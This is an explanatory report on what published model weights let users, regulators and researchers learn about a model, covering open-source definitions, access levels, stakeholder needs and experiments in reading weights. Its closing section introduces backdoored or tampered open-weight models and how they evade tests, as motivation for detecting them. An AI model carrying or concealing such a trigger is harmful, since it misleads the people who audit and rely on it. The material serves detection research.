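# What access to model weights gives users, regulators and researchers who want to understand a model's behaviour

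## What model weights are and what a release contains

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Together with the model's architecture, the fixed set of calculations that use these numbers, they determine what the model computes for any input. Some developers publish the weights as files that anyone can download, and these models are called open-weight. Other developers, including those of the strongest models, keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send inputs and receive outputs.

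Someone who downloads the weights can run the model, look inside it and change it, but this access does not by itself explain the model's behaviour. A bank could have all the weights of a model that helped it reject a loan application and still be unable to tell the applicant why. How much the weights help explain such a decision depends partly on what kind of numbers they are and partly on what else the developer publishes.

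### From text to output

A language model works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers, also set by training, and these lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and adds up the products. Some layers also combine numbers from different tokens, so that the list for "bank" depends on whether "river" is nearby. The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software uses these to pick the next token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation until it reaches an end marker or a length limit. The sample code on Amazon's download page for Ergo, a model for programming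 tasks, runs the tokenizer and then the model, and converts the output back to text, with a limit of 256 new tokens.

A single unit in one layer is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose it takes three inputs, has the weights 0.5, −1 and 0.25, and follows the rule that a negative sum becomes zero. With the inputs 2, 1 and 4 it computes

(2 × 0.5) + (1 × −1) + (4 × 0.25) = 1 − 1 + 1 = 1

and its output is 1. With the inputs 0, 3 and 4 the sum is 0 − 3 + 1 = −2, and the output is 0. The weights were the same both times. The outputs, 1 and 0, are activations: intermediate numbers that exist only while the model processes a particular input. The architecture is everything about the unit that training left alone, such as its having three inputs and its rule for negative sums. If someone changes the second weight from −1 to 1, the first set of inputs gives 3 instead of 1, and every later unit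 that takes this output as an input receives a different number.

The weights 0.5, −1 and 0.25 don't show what the unit is for. That depends on what its three inputs stand for, which depends on the layers before it. In a large model, the weights used can also vary from token to token. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters (the weights plus a few other learned numbers), but Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Amazon Ergo* that only 55 billion of them are used to process any one token. In this design, called a mixture of experts, a small component inside the model selects a few blocks of weights for each token and leaves the rest idle. So no one can tell which weights contributed to an output without running the model on the input.

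### What comes with the weight files

A weight file is useless without some description of the architecture, so developers who publish weights also publish other files. Liu's *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905* is a copy of an older model by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, posted to another page of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. It contains the weights in 62 numbered parts, a licence, a readme, configuration files that specify the architecture, a template for laying out conversations, and guides to deploying the model and connecting it with other software.

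These files are enough to use the model. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, notes in its explainer on open weights that releases usually leave out the material that would show how the model was made. The table compares the usual practice with the Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

| Item | What it is | Usual open-weight release | Open-source AI under the Initiative's definition |
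|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | The learned numbers at the end of training | Yes | Required |
| Architecture and inference code | The plan of the calculation and the program that runs it | Yes | Required |
| Tokenizer | The program that turns text into tokens and back | Yes | Required |
| Licence | The terms of use | Yes, often the developer's own | Terms that the Initiative approves |
| Training code | The programs that prepared the data and trained the model | No | Required |
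| Training data | The texts and other material the model learned from | No, and at most a partial description | Full description, with sources for whatever others can obtain |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Copies of the weights saved during training | No | Optional |
| Evaluations | Test results, and the code that produced them | Results, on tests the developer chose | Testing code required |

A series of releases can make up for missing checkpoints to a small degree. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the company's newest model as Kimi K3 with further training. Moonshot had already published the weights of Kimi K3, so anyone can compare the model before and after that last stage. This comparison doesn't cover the earlier stages, in which the model acquired most of its abilities.

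The evaluations also call for some caution. Amazon (2026) gave Ergo 65.4 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro 58.6 on an internal programming test, but when Amazon ran the public test DeepSWE, Kimi scored higher, with 77.9 to Ergo's 74.2. Results for the same model can also vary between testers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, the French company Mistral reports 41% for its model Large 4, while Amazon measured 30.1%. The two may have used different settings, or Amazon may have tested the earlier preview version, for which Mistral reports 28%. Published weights allow a third party to rerun the test, though they don't prevent such disagreements.

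### Open weights and open source

Journalists and companies often call any downloadable model "open source". The difference between downloadable and open-source models matters in practice. It also matters legally, because the European Union's AI Act exempts some open-source models from part of its documentation requirements.

Under version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition, an AI system is open source if anyone may use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To allow this, the developer must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and information about the data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The developer does not always have to release the data itself. A hospital that trained a model on patient records could meet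 the data requirement by describing the records, where they came from, and how the hospital selected, labelled and filtered them. The same conditions apply to the parts of a system, so "open source weights" is correct only if the code and data information behind the weights are public too.

In the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James grants that open weights are a real gain over closed models. Users can run the model on their own machines or choose a host, and they can fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. But she objects that they can modify it only within limits and cannot fully study it. The weights give "some insight" into why a model gave a certain output and whether to trust it, but she says users need the code and the data to settle those questions. Her example is Olmo, a language model that the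 research institute Ai2 released with its full training dataset and its checkpoints. Researchers inserted new information into the training data and observed how the model memorised and then forgot it.

Steen-James's main point is sound, but she overstates it in places. She writes that open-weight models share only their weights, although actual releases include at least the architecture and usually the code to run it. Part of the Olmo experiment is also possible with weights alone, since anyone with enough hardware can train an open-weight model on some invented facts and observe how it forgets them. Outsiders cannot repeat this at an earlier stage of training, or check the original data to see whether the model had already been trained on a given real fact. Someone who asks why a model gave an output may want to know how it calculated that output from the input. The weights and architecture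 fully specify that calculation, however hard they are to interpret. But if the question is how training produced a model that calculates in this way, the weights are only the end result.

In *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compares an open-weight release to a cake without the recipe. Without access to the training data, a regulator cannot check whether the data is biased against women or minorities, and a scientist cannot check whether it contains the answers to a test.

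Few models meet the full standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases provided the data information that the Initiative's definition requires. But *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists several fully open models, including Olmo, Pythia, SmolLM and Marin. The classification of some models is disputed. Marcus counts Nvidia's Nemotron models as truly open, whereas Lambert puts them in an intermediate category because Nvidia released much of the training data but not all.

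The best-known releases of late 2026 are open-weight. Mistral published the weights of Large 4 in late October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Moonshot followed on 4 November with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (TechNode, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*). Amazon released Ergo on 1 December under its own licence, which Cornelißen calls generous but not open-source. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest of the three. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured its lag by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December that model was 93 days old, and the equivalent model for Ergo was 177 days old. These figures grow daily until the next open release (Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came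 out), so an average is more informative. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The true lag may be longer because, as Raschka notes, companies may reach these scores earlier with models they keep private.

### Levels of access

The developers of the strongest models therefore decide how much outsiders can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classifies the possible kinds of access, and most of its terms are now common.

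*Black-box access* is the ability to send inputs and see outputs, which every chatbot customer has. It is enough to run a set of test questions or to try by hand to provoke harmful answers.

*Grey-box access* adds some further information, but the term is used loosely. It can mean the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next token, a selection of activations, or, more broadly, the logs of a system in operation. Anyone who offers or requests grey-box access should therefore specify which information they mean, because each kind has different uses. Token probabilities, for instance, help a tester search for inputs that break the model's safeguards. Logs don't help with that search, but they show what real users asked.

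*White-box access* means access to a model's weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it. Gradients measure how much a result would change if a weight or an input changed slightly. An evaluator with this access can search for failures by calculation rather than guesswork and trace the mechanisms inside the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it in principle, but the largest models need hardware that few people own.

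A developer can also grant *supervised access*, which gives chosen people white-box or grey-box access under conditions, without publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues describe one strong version, which they call "de facto white-box" access, where evaluators can indirectly run any process they like on the model but cannot copy its parameters. In Casper and colleagues' comparison, this arrangement allows every method of testing or inspection that full white-box access allows. If that is right, publishing the weights lets more people examine the model and removes the developer's control over who they are and what they examine, but does not increase what a sufficiently equipped auditor can find out.

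White-box access, which includes the weights, does not by itself let an auditor evaluate the training data or the developer's methods. Casper and colleagues define a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data, source code, internal test results and deployment details. A developer can grant it with or without the weights.

### Other sources of understanding

Much of what people know about AI models comes from sources other than the weights. One such source is *behavioural testing*, which means running a model on chosen inputs and measuring the outputs. It needs only black-box access and directly measures what the model does, but there are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so the result always depends on which ones the tester thought to try.

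*Documentation* is the developer's written account of a model's data, training, evaluations, intended uses and limits. It ranges from a one-page summary, often called a model card, to complete records of training and testing. Casper and colleagues warn against treating the two as equivalent. Documentation can include facts that nobody could recover from the weights, such as why the developer left out a data source, but readers have to take much of the documentation on trust.

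An *explanation* is an account of why a model produced an output, or tends to behave a certain way, in terms its recipient can use. It may draw on tests, documents or the model's internals, and a chatbot will also produce one about itself on request. A faithful explanation matches what caused the output. The US standards agency NIST, which Casper and colleagues quote, similarly requires that an explanation "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output". An explanation can be clear, plausible and welcome and still fail that requirement, and the recipient usually can't tell.

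## What users, regulators and researchers each need to know

Suppose a clinic runs a chatbot built on an open-weight model. A man on the blood thinner warfarin asks it which painkiller to take for his back, and it recommends ibuprofen, which raises his risk of serious bleeding. The clinic's nurses also use the chatbot to sort appointment requests, and one of them follows its advice and tells a woman with chest pain that she can wait a week. The two patients, the clinic, the health regulator and the researchers who study such models will all ask why this happened, but they won't all need the same kind of explanation.

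Their questions are of five kinds:

- *Behaviour:* What will the model do? In this case, how often does it recommend a dangerous combination of drugs, and does the wording of the question matter?
- *Mechanism:* What inside the model causes that behaviour? Perhaps training never gave the model the fact that the two drugs interact. Or perhaps the fact is there, but had no effect on the part of the calculation that picked the painkiller.
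- *Provenance:* Where did the model come from? This covers who trained it, on what data, and what the clinic changed afterwards.
- *Identity:* Is the deployed model the one that someone examined? If the clinic runs a compressed copy or an older version, or adds instructions of its own, a published safety test may not apply to it.
- *Justification:* Why did the clinic make this decision about this person? The woman wants to know what in her request led to the delay, and whether that was a good reason.

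Answering one question can leave the others open. Even with a complete account of how the chatbot rated the woman's request as low priority, the clinic would still have to justify letting a chatbot rate chest pain at all.

### Who needs which answer

The table sets out what each group needs, how precisely and how fast. The times are estimates for a case like this one.

| Question | End user | Deployer | Affected person | Regulator | Researcher |
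|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Whether this answer is safe to act on; seconds | Error rates for its own uses; before launch and after each update | Whether such errors are common; before the deadline for a complaint | Error rates that would survive a legal challenge; weeks, or hours if people are in danger | Measurements that others can repeat; months |
| Mechanism | Seldom needed | Enough to choose a repair; days | Seldom needed | Enough to settle a disputed cause; months | A causal account that holds up in experiments; months or years |
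| Provenance | The maker's name; at first use | Licence, outline of the data, known weaknesses; before adoption | Which organisation is responsible; before the deadline | Records complete enough to check against the law; weeks | Data and training history in full; no fixed deadline |
| Identity | Whether a published warning covers this product; at once | Exact version and settings; at each update | The version in use on the day; before the deadline | The version in use on the day, with proof; weeks | The exact file; before each experiment |
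| Justification | A reason or source for the advice; seconds | Reasons that staff can pass on; the same day | The true, specific reasons in plain words; days or weeks | Reasons in a sample of cases; weeks | Seldom needed, except as a subject of study |

If a man with a bad back is deciding whether to take a tablet, a prominent warning to ask a pharmacist might save him. Downloading the model's weights would not help him decide.

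The woman may never have seen the chatbot, so she first needs to know that the nurse used one. She then needs a reason she can respond to. "Your request was rated low priority" doesn't identify anything she could correct. If the clinic tells her that the chatbot had no access to her cardiac history, she can supply it and ask for a new decision.

The clinic has to reproduce the failure, which requires the conversation, the model version and its own instructions to the chatbot. It can block questions about medicines the same afternoon without knowing what caused the failure. It will want to know more before it allows them again, because a fix that works for ibuprofen may not work for aspirin.

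The regulator has to find out whether this was a single bad answer or a pattern, and whether other clinics use the same model. How far it can compel clinics to answer depends on its legal powers. Researchers want to know why language models make such mistakes, and may have no interest in this clinic. They can spend months on the question, but their result is of little use if they can't say exactly which file they tested.

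### Studies of what people need

Most studies of these needs come from research on explainable AI, which develops methods for making AI systems' outputs understandable. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) argues that calling a system interpretable makes no sense without saying to whom. It distinguishes six roles: the system's creators, the operators who enter inputs and receive outputs, the executors who make decisions with its help, the people subject to those decisions, the people whose data trained the system, and the examiners who audit or investigate it. One person can have several roles, as the man in the clinic example does by being an operator, an executor and the person subject to the decision.

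Tomsett and colleagues also separated explanation, which is information about why a model produced a particular output, from transparency, which is information about a system's workings and training data. In their analysis, creators and examiners need both, while an executor who doesn't operate the system gains little from transparency. Weights are a form of transparency, so on this view publishing them mainly helps people who build or examine models. People whose data trained the model also need transparency, but weights don't help them much, since they can't look up their own records there. Deleting those records from the dataset doesn't remove their influence either, because a neural network's weights stay the same until someone retrains it.

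In *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021), Suresh, Gomez and colleagues argued that a person's role is a poor guide to what they need. Doctors and patients are both "consumers" of a diagnostic model, but they have different medical knowledge and need different explanations. Their framework therefore describes what people know separately from what they want to do, and they checked it against 58 papers on interpretability. They listed seven objectives: to improve a model, check that it complies with rules, decide how to act on its output, justify that action, find out how it uses one's data, learn about a subject, and contest a decision. Any group in the table may have several of these objectives. A nurse with no training in machine learning may be the first to notice that the chatbot makes mistakes when patients use a brand name for warfarin, and so may do more to help fix it than an engineer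 who has the weights.

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, reviewed the interests and demands of the main groups. They distinguished between whether a system has a desired property and whether a person can tell. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a review for the construction industry, applies this distinction to a construction manager who uses AI to assess safety risks and needs to judge whether its output is accurate. Publishing weights can help people judge whether a model is safe or fair, but only if they can examine it or trust someone who has. It doesn't in itself make the model safer or fairer. Langer and colleagues also complained that researchers had developed many explanation methods without checking whether they met anyone's needs.

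These three studies rest on scenarios and published literature, so they are better evidence of what people might need than of what they do need. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) looked at practice in industry and found that people's needs depended on their role in the organisation and the stage of the project, and that colleagues negotiated over what counted as interpretable.

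Designers of explanations can overlook the people a system affects, as happened in Portugal. The national employment agency there uses a system that rates unemployed people as having a low, medium or high risk of staying out of work for a year or more. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich, 2022) reports that job counsellors saw the main factors that had raised or lowered each person's score, estimated with a standard method called SHAP, while policy officials received an audit of the whole system for bias. The designers did not consider the unemployed people, although someone rated as low risk might well want to appeal to get more help. Bell and colleagues recommend that designers first identify the people concerned, then establish what those people want to achieve and which question they need answered, and only then choose a method.

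The counsellors who did receive the Portuguese explanations became more confident in their decisions, but their decisions got somewhat worse. So an organisation that asks its staff whether explanations help may get a misleading answer.

The Portuguese system takes a limited set of inputs, such as age, profession and length of unemployment, and a counsellor can make sense of a list of the three that mattered most. A chatbot takes free text, and a list of the words that most affected its answer is harder to use. Newer work extends the older lists of stakeholders to such systems. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) includes advocacy groups, insurers, and verification bodies that act as intermediaries between developers and regulators. The clinic can't meet the needs of both regulators and users with one document. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that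 the groups' needs can conflict, since regulators and auditors often require formal, rigorous documentation while end users want something simple.

### Disclosure and understanding

Researchers debated whether disclosure makes computer systems understandable well before anyone published a chatbot's weights. In 2016 Jenna Burrell, who studies the social effects of technology, distinguished three sources of opacity. A company or government may keep a system secret. The public may lack the technical skill to understand it. And a machine-learning system may work on such a scale, and in a way so unlike human reasoning, that even experts with full access can't follow it.

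Publishing a model's weights removes some of the secrecy for everyone, but the training data, the clinic's instructions to its chatbot and the logs of its conversations remain secret unless someone releases those too. Lack of skill is as much of an obstacle as before, although a patients' group could now hire an expert who doesn't need the developer's permission. Scale is still a problem for both the developer and outsiders, but many more people can work on it.

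Developers have always had the weights of their own models, yet Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, notes that they are often the first to call for additional explanations. Following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, he treats a system as opaque to a particular person if that person doesn't know the elements they need to explain its behaviour. These elements differ from person to person. A bank teller who operates a loan-assessment system has to know what the input fields mean and which output to pass on, while an engineer has to know which internal variables to change. Zednik argues that, for most people, the values of the weights are the wrong kind of element. Even an engineer may learn more from patterns that don't correspond to any individual weight.

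*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) makes the best-known argument against relying on disclosure. It argues that publishing a decision system's source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that the system's decisions are fair. Publishing the code is insufficient partly because laypeople can't read it and even experts struggle to predict from it what a program will do. The code of a machine-learning system is even less informative, because it shows how the system learns but not the rule it learned from the data. An open-weight release includes that rule, but in a form that hardly anyone can read.

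Their other objections apply to weights almost unchanged. People who know the published rule can still wonder whether the organisation used it in their own case. Anyone can verify that two downloaded files are identical, but the woman with chest pain can't inspect the clinic's server. Kroll and colleagues also give the example of a lottery whose software is entirely public but whose result nobody can reproduce, because the random numbers will be different next time. Chatbots usually generate text partly at random too, so the same weights may produce a safe answer one time and a dangerous one the next. Systems also change over time. A published weight file has the advantage of staying the same, unlike a service that the developer keeps updating, but the clinic may have moved to another version before an expert finishes studying the file.

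Kroll and colleagues use cryptography to show that disclosure isn't necessary. An organisation can publish a commitment, which is a short code computed from its secret decision rule. If anyone changed the rule, the code would no longer match. The organisation can later provide a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check that the committed rule produced a particular decision without seeing the rule. Their main example is the lottery the US State Department uses to award some visas. Such a proof would answer the identity question better than published weights do, because it connects the rule to the actual decision. They admit that the methods can be inefficient for some applications, and a large language model involves far more calculation than a lottery.

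Also, the proof would show only that the organisation had applied its rule consistently. The clinic could prove that it used one fixed model for every patient even if the model had recommended ibuprofen to all those on warfarin. Kroll and colleagues accept that consistency doesn't make a rule good. Kim (2017) replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code. Likewise, an auditor with access to the weights who found nothing objectionable in the model would still have to check what happened to the patients.

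Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford go further in *Seeing without knowing*, which lists ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. Some are political. Exposure changes little if nobody has the power to act on it, and it burdens individuals with finding and interpreting the information. Others concern whether seeing a system is enough to understand it. When Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers had total access to the system and still couldn't say precisely where the problem lay. Ananny and Crawford conclude that people who want to hold a system accountable should examine the organisations and people involved as well as its internals. This seems right for the woman with chest pain. The weights don't show the nurse's workload or the clinic's decision to use a chatbot for this task, and both contributed to her delay.

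Their argument is weaker against the kind of access that researchers want. They say that people learn about a complex system by interacting with it, not just by looking at it. That is a good objection to publishing only a code listing, but open weights also let researchers interact with the model. Researchers need some access to the model's internals to answer the mechanism question.

### Relying on experts

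A few experts with access to a model could examine it on everyone's behalf, just as regulators and pharmacists interpret drug trials for patients, most of whom can't do it themselves. This is a good reply to the arguments from lack of skill. It works best for behaviour and mechanism, because a fault in the weights affects every clinic that uses them, so one competent team can find it for all of them. It works less well for identity and justification, where someone has to examine the particular clinic and decision.

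The experts also have to be independent enough for others to believe them. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish internal auditors, external auditors hired by the organisation, and third parties it doesn't hire, such as regulators and journalists. They add that auditors are audited too, and that government bodies oversee them in finance. Publishing weights makes it much easier to be a third party, but it doesn't fund the work. Cen and Alur warn that a team of experts can't adapt its methods to every system's internals. They would give all auditors at least black-box access, partly because nobody can dispute that the outputs came from the system, and more access where the question requires it.

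Someone must also be able to check the experts' reports. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) tested a language model as an auditor. It had to identify the issues in 60 passages from AI policy documents and cite evidence for its findings. Yoo kept the passages and instructions the same and varied the evidence. In one condition the auditor received notes on the text, and in another it received readings from inside a second, small model, taken with tools that try to label what the activations represent. Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5. With the internal evidence, the auditor cited 10.1 items per report instead of 3.9, but the score for tying claims to the passage fell from 4.52 to 3.25. With both kinds of evidence, its reports were slightly more useful than with the notes alone (4.92 against 4.68), but it also misused evidence more.

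In another condition, Yoo gave the auditor internal evidence from a different passage. In 39 of the 60 cases, the report scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse of evidence, and only three of those 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak. The auditor was a small model and could find the right answers in the passages without any internal evidence, so the experiment is a poor test of how well a skilled person could use a model's internals to find a fault in it. But it does show that a plausible, mostly correct report can be full of irrelevant references to a model's internals. Readers of such reports need a second expert who can repeat the analysis, and published weights make this possible.

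A sound report is useful only if someone acts on it. *Transparent to whom?* (2018) concludes that algorithms cannot be held accountable without a critical audience. In the clinic's case, this audience might include a medical regulator, a patients' association and the clinic's own doctors. They need findings they can use, such as which drug combinations the chatbot gets wrong and in which versions. They also need a way to report failures to the experts, who may not think to test the phrases patients use.

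Investigating the woman's complaint requires records that only the clinic can keep. Tomsett and colleagues point out that anyone who investigates a past decision needs either a stored explanation or a system that responds as it did at the time. To rerun the chatbot, the clinic would have to save her request, its instructions to the chatbot, the settings and the exact model version. Open weights help with the model version because the clinic can keep its own copy, whereas the provider of a closed model can withdraw an old version. Even if the rerun reproduced the chatbot's advice, the nurse would still have to explain why she followed it.

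## What can be read from the weights without running the model

A researcher who wants to know why the clinic's chatbot recommended ibuprofen could start by opening the weight file. The weights and architecture fully specify the model's calculations, so a patient enough reader might find the answer there. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, the Bau Lab, an academic research group, asks why researchers don't train a second model to turn weights into interpretations. Much of the work it describes has more modest aims, such as recovering the training settings or test scores of small image models. In November 2026 several teams made a more ambitious attempt by giving the weights, printed as text, to general-purpose language models.

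### What the file shows directly

Some facts about a model can be read from its weight file without interpretation. The file stores the weights in named blocks called tensors, and a few lines of code will list the name and dimensions of each one. The list gives the model's size, the number and width of its layers, and the size of its vocabulary. The dimensions may also suggest what the model is for. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that a network with 32 × 32 inputs and ten outputs looks like one trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. But this is a guess, because a network that sorts satellite images could have the same dimensions.

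If the file derives from a known model, subtracting one set of weights from the other shows which tensors changed. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) describes an edit that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra made to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model that often got stuck repeating itself. The edit changed 131,072 weights in two layers, 0.016% of the total, and subtraction locates every one of them. Finding out what the edit was for requires running both versions. On a mathematics test, the share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33% after the edit. Ordinary further training is harder to locate because it tends to make small changes to all the weights.

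A weights file can also contain information about the training data. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, asked Astra to adapt a photo classifier to pictures with some colour values missing, without showing it any pictures. One layer of the classifier stored how much the output of each of 96 pattern detectors had varied over the training photographs. Astra treated these figures as 96 equations, solved them for how neighbouring colour values vary together, and used the result to estimate the missing values. It succeeded in 49 of 50 cases. However, it recovered only a statistical summary of the photographs, and most language models have no layer that stores one.

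### Why a single weight has no fixed meaning

To go beyond such facts, a reader has to interpret the weights themselves. A tiny network shows why reading them one at a time doesn't work. It has two inputs, two hidden units (units between the inputs and the output) and one output. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The output is a weighted sum of the two results. The table gives the weights of this network and of a rewritten version.

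| | Weight from input 1 | Weight from input 2 | Weight to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, hidden unit 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Original, hidden unit 2 | 4 | −6 | −5 |
| Rewritten, hidden unit 1 | −4 | 6 | 5 |
| Rewritten, hidden unit 2 | −2 | −1 | −3 |

If both inputs are 1, the hidden units of the original receive 2 + 1 = 3 and 4 − 6 = −2, and the output is

3 × tanh(3) − 5 × tanh(−2) = 2.985 + 4.820 = 7.805

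In the rewritten version they receive −4 + 6 = 2 and −2 − 1 = −3, and the output is

5 × tanh(2) − 3 × tanh(−3) = 4.820 + 2.985 = 7.805

All six numbers in the file are different, but the two networks give the same output for every input. The first change swapped the hidden units, which makes no difference because the output only adds them up. The second change reversed the sign of every weight into and out of each hidden unit. Since tanh(−s) = −tanh(s), this reverses the sign of each unit's activation, and the reversed output weight cancels the effect.

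The weight from input 1 to hidden unit 1 therefore has no meaning on its own. It is 2 in one file and −4 in another that computes the same function. A layer of n tanh units has n! × 2ⁿ such versions, which is 8 for this network and more than 10⁴⁵ for a layer of 32 units. Units that turn negative sums into zero don't allow the sign change, but someone can double all the weights into such a unit and halve those out of it without changing the function. Subtracting one file's weights from another's is informative only if one model descends from the other, because two models trained separately could behave alike and still differ in every weight.

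Some combinations of weights stay the same in both versions. Input 1 feeds the hidden units through the weights 2 and 4 in the original and −4 and −2 in the rewritten version, so their combined size is √(2² + 4²) = √20 in both. For input 2, it is √37 in both. Inputs and outputs keep their places when the hidden units are reordered, so a reader who knows what each input stands for can tell from these sizes how strongly the network responds to it.

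Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, used this kind of rewriting as a test. He reordered the hidden units of several trained networks, checked that the outputs hadn't changed, and asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 what each network did. On networks that played Atari games, Claude was right in 14 of 20 attempts with the original order and 6 of 8 with the new one. The reordering made little difference to Claude, and Kundu came to consider it an almost trivial test.

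### Naming the game

Kundu was replicating *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), a widely read post from MIT that coined the term weight-space programming for using language models to read, repair and write the weights of other networks. For their first reading test, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues trained four small networks to play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a 10 × 10 grid, and pasted the 17,253 weights of each network into a prompt for Astra. They asked which game the network had learned to play, and told Astra not to use code, calculators or other tools. Astra named all four games. From the weights of three small image generators, it also worked out which one drew circles, which drew squares and which drew triangles, but it took the shapes to be outlines when they were filled.

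*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-day replication that a team at the Alan Turing Institute began the day after the post appeared. The team showed each of the four game networks three times to Astra and three times to Claude Opus 5.5. Each model named the game correctly in all 12 attempts. When the team shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps the same numbers but destroys the connections between particular inputs and particular units, both models did no better than chance. The models were therefore using the arrangement of the weights rather than guessing from the prompt.

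A single successful attempt is weaker evidence than repeated trials. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) reported that an open-weight model small enough for his laptop had recognised Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout from weights, after about an hour's work on each. When Goworek and colleagues ran the same model 33 times per game, it was right in 50 of 132 attempts. This was better than its 17 of 116 on shuffled weights, but far from reliable.

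The networks were also unusually easy to read. Their input consisted of five numbers for each cell of the grid, with labels such as "agent" for the player's piece, "moving objects" and "obstacles". Of the 17,253 weights, 16,000 connected one of these inputs directly to a unit in the first layer. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) used three lines of code to calculate the combined size of the weights leaving each input, the same measure as √20 in the example above, and plotted the results as a heatmap. The map for Breakout shows the player's paddle as a line along the bottom row, and the map for Pac-Man shows the maze. Goworek and colleagues explain that if no object of a given kind ever appears in a cell, that input is always zero, so training never adjusts its weights and they keep their small starting values. The map is therefore close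 to a record of where objects appeared on the board.

To test whether Astra could read more than the layout, the team trained networks on three new games. In one, Whac-A-Mole, the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing to do nothing. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts. An earlier network with less training had used only six of the holes, and Astra had identified exactly those six. But it mistakenly described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it and avoiding the hitting action. In a second game, the player was an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship and dodges its bullets. Astra described the layout almost perfectly but missed that the ship fired the bullets, and it called the game Frogger every time.

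Astra did better once on the third game, in which the player stays on the middle row and the "up" and "down" actions fire shots. In one of three attempts, it noticed that these actions had strong weights although the player never moved up or down, and inferred that they fired at targets above and below. This inference about how the game works was an exception, and an auditor would usually need to know the kind of thing Astra missed. For example, a map of which words a medical chatbot responds to wouldn't show which drug it then recommends.

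### Answers that came from habit

Kundu removed the layout. His Atari networks received the 128 bytes of the console's memory instead of a grid, so an input's position didn't indicate an object's position. Claude recognised Pong and Freeway in all five attempts and Breakout in four, but never Ms. Pac-Man. It correctly identified from the weights which bytes each network depended on most. To work out what those bytes stood for, however, it often relied on memory maps that hobbyists and researchers have published for these games, and it couldn't recall one that fitted Ms. Pac-Man.

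When Claude had nothing to recall, it often gave the most familiar answer. Kundu trained networks on four simple control tasks and added unused inputs and outputs so that their dimensions wouldn't reveal the task. He accidentally chose the dimensions of LunarLander, a well-known task, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. Its stated confidence was about 82% on the wrong answers, no lower than on the right ones. After Kundu changed the dimensions, most answers named another task with matching dimensions. Claude was right in all seven responses that mentioned that some inputs might be unused and wrong in all 21 that didn't.

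Other tests had similar results. Claude described the network that drew circles as a generator of handwritten digits in all seven attempts. It said "English" in all 15 attempts to identify the training language of three small language models, one trained on English, one on Python code and one on romanised Japanese. (Takehi and colleagues had reported six correct answers out of six on a similar test with Astra.) Claude did recognise all ten untrained networks as untrained, so it wasn't simply inventing a purpose for every network. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* similarly found that the language model it tested did the local arithmetic accurately and recognised familiar patterns in weights, but found no evidence that the model could trace what an arbitrary network computes.

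Anyone who commissions an audit based on reading the weights should ask for control cases, such as shuffled weights or a network trained on something else. If the audit gives the same answer for either, the answer didn't come from the model's weights.

### Looking for poisoned models

Takehi and colleagues suggested that language models might find hidden problems in a network without running it. This would help a regulator who suspects that someone has tampered with an open-weight model. The tampering may have added a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that only a certain trigger sets off, and tests that don't include the trigger can easily miss it. Takehi and colleagues didn't test the idea, but Goworek and colleagues did.

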